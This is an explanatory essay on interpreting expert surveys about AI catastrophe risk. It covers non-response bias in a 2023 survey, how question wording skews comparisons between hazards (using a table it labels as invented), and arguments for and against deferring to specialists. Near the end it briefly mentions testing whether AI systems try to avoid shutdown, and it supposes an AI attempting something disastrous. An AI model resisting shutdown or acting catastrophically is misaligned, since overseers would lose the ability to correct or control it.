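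Researchers can use public records to check whether people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Grace and colleagues compared 369 people who had answered their 2023 survey with 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, women 66%, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%. Most of these traits had little to do with what respondents thought about AI's effects, so the imbalances are unlikely to have changed the results much. But public records don't show how worried people are about AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a report on an earlier survey, acknowledges that such a comparison can rule out a large bias only from the traits that researchers measured.

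Pollsters often give extra weight to groups with lower response rates, such as people in industry. This corrects the balance between industry and academia, but if worried academics were more likely to respond than calm ones, the survey will still overstate concern among academics.

A more direct check is to pursue people who didn't answer. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an AI survey more than a decade earlier whose organisers picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email. Only three then answered. They expected human-level AI somewhat earlier than the average respondent did, so there was no sign that sceptics had stayed away, but three people are too few to show much. One person had refused to take part, saying, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

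Researchers can also test for this bias by randomly varying the incentives to respond. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), a survey of academics about research funding, did this with payments and reminders. If a payment brings in extra respondents who are less worried than the rest, the people who still refuse are probably less worried too. If the extra respondents answer like everyone else, the assumptions in the lower rows of the table become more plausible.

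It also helps to ask whether respondents' prior interest in the topic could have skewed the results. Only 10.3% of respondents to the 2023 survey said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, removing them would lower the share of respondents who did so from 58% to about 53%. People with a milder interest could still be overrepresented.

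### Comparing surveys about different hazards

A reader may also want to know which field is more worried. Suppose one pollster surveys virologists about pandemics, another surveys AI researchers about AI, and everyone answers honestly. The invented medians below show how each group would answer four possible questions.

| Chance that the hazard kills | Virologists on pandemics | AI researchers on AI |
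|---|---|---|
| At least a million people within ten years | 20% | 2% |
| At least a million people by 2100 | 80% | 30% |
| More than 10% of humanity within ten years | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| More than 10% of humanity by 2100 | 4% | 10% |

Changing the death toll or the period in a survey question can change which group of experts looks more worried, even if nobody's views change. Suppose virologists expect frequent pandemics that rarely become enormous, while AI researchers expect little harm from AI soon but much more later. If pollsters ask each group about the risk it studies causing a million deaths by 2100, the virologists look far more worried. If the threshold is 10% of humanity by 2100, the AI researchers look more worried. If it is 10% of humanity within ten years, the virologists do again.

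The wording of a question can also reverse the order of the estimates. Suppose the AI researchers think there is a 20% chance that AI will surpass people at everything within ten years, and that only such an AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If the pollster tells them to assume that such an AI will exist by then, their answer for the next ten years rises from 0.2% to 1%, twice the virologists' figure.

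The worst comparisons combine surveys that asked about different outcomes over different periods. For example, if one survey asked AI researchers about AI causing a million deaths by 2100 and another asked virologists about a pandemic killing a tenth of humanity within ten years, a journalist could wrongly report that AI researchers are 60 times as worried as virologists.

Comparison is even harder when a survey asks how much concern a danger deserves instead of how likely it is. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents said that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues note that people may give such an answer because they consider a scenario very likely, very harmful or both, and that the survey results can't show which.

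Nearly identical questions can produce very different figures. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who chose to attend an event at Harvard answered a version of the 2023 extinction question. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The paper lists several likely causes of the gap, including who came, a change in the wording, a choice of ranges instead of a blank to fill in, and more than two years of AI progress. The two figures alone can't show how much each cause mattered.

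### The case for listening to the specialists

Readers can check the accident record of a familiar hazard instead of asking what specialists fear. A new hazard has no such record, and waiting for one could be disastrous. Price argues that in such cases people should listen to whoever is best placed to know, especially when the message is unwelcome.

Price's example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in its booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. The day before the launch in January 1986, they argued for hours against going ahead. Under pressure from NASA, Thiokol's managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven people on board. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 flights, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about one in 100. Two shuttles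 were lost in 135 flights, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

This is a good example of specialists knowing better than their managers, but people remember it because the engineers were right. A fair test would also count the launches that went well despite engineers' objections, since those show how often engineers are alarmed when the danger is small. Price also concedes that the Thiokol engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas AI researchers are warning about systems that don't exist yet.

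Price also argues from the consequences of being wrong. Emergency rooms treat many patients for heart attacks they aren't having, because sending home a patient who is having one would be much worse. Wrongly dismissing a danger to everyone alive would be worse still, so Price thinks those who dismiss it need a far stronger case than those who raise it. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

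That argument lowers the probability at which people should act, but gives no reason to think the probability is high. It also makes it less important to decide exactly how far to defer to specialists. A reader who moves from 1% to 1.5% after hearing an alarmed specialist was already about 100,000 times above Price's limit. One objection is that this reasoning would forbid almost anything, since somebody can always imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh a tiny probability. Price replies that the probabilities specialists give for AI are far from tiny. That reply works only if those figures deserve some trust, so the argument still depends partly on the specialists' judgement.

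### The case against deferring to them

Mizrahi, a philosopher, argues that an expert's opinion is good evidence only if it makes a claim significantly more likely to be true, and that studies of expert performance show that it doesn't. In the terms used above, the multiplier would be close to 1. This is hard to believe as a general claim, since astronomers are much better than other people at predicting eclipses. It is more plausible for long-range forecasts about society, where experts rarely find out whether they were right.

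Grace and colleagues accept much of this about their own respondents, who, as far as the team knows, have no unusual skill at forecasting. The respondents' answers were so far apart that most of them must be wrong, and small changes in wording moved the results. The team still argues that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess, because they know the technology and how quickly it progresses. The team adds that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate. That is true when some guesses are too high and others too low, but averaging won't remove an error that most of the field shares.

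A forecast of catastrophe has several steps, and knowing how to build AI helps with only some of them. Suppose an engineer gives a 50% chance that AI will surpass people this century, a 20% chance that such an AI would attempt something disastrous, and a 20% chance that companies and governments would fail to stop it, which multiply to 2%. The engineer has relevant knowledge about the first two numbers, but the third is a judgement about institutions. Someone who has studied how governments handle emergencies might put it at 80%, which would raise the result to 8%. The engineer's lack of social expertise is therefore a reason to distrust the 2% figure, but not to assume the true risk is lower.

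A reader could study the arguments instead of deferring to anyone. The LessWrong essay *Argument screens off authority* maintains that someone who fully knows the arguments has little left to learn from the authority of the people making them. Few readers know the arguments that well, and Goldman points out that laypeople often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. Laypeople can at least notice if one side keeps answering the other's objections and gets no answer to its own, although a skilled debater can give that impression without knowing more.

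Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best guide. Hardly anyone in 2000 could have checked a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to. Forecasts about what AI can do have been checked this way, and neither the experts nor the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did especially well. A forecast of extinction can't be checked in time to help anyone. Predictions about steps that might lead to extinction, such as whether AI systems will try to avoid being shut down in realistic tests, are more useful. A specialist who had repeatedly got those right while colleagues got them wrong would deserve much more weight than one more signature on a letter.
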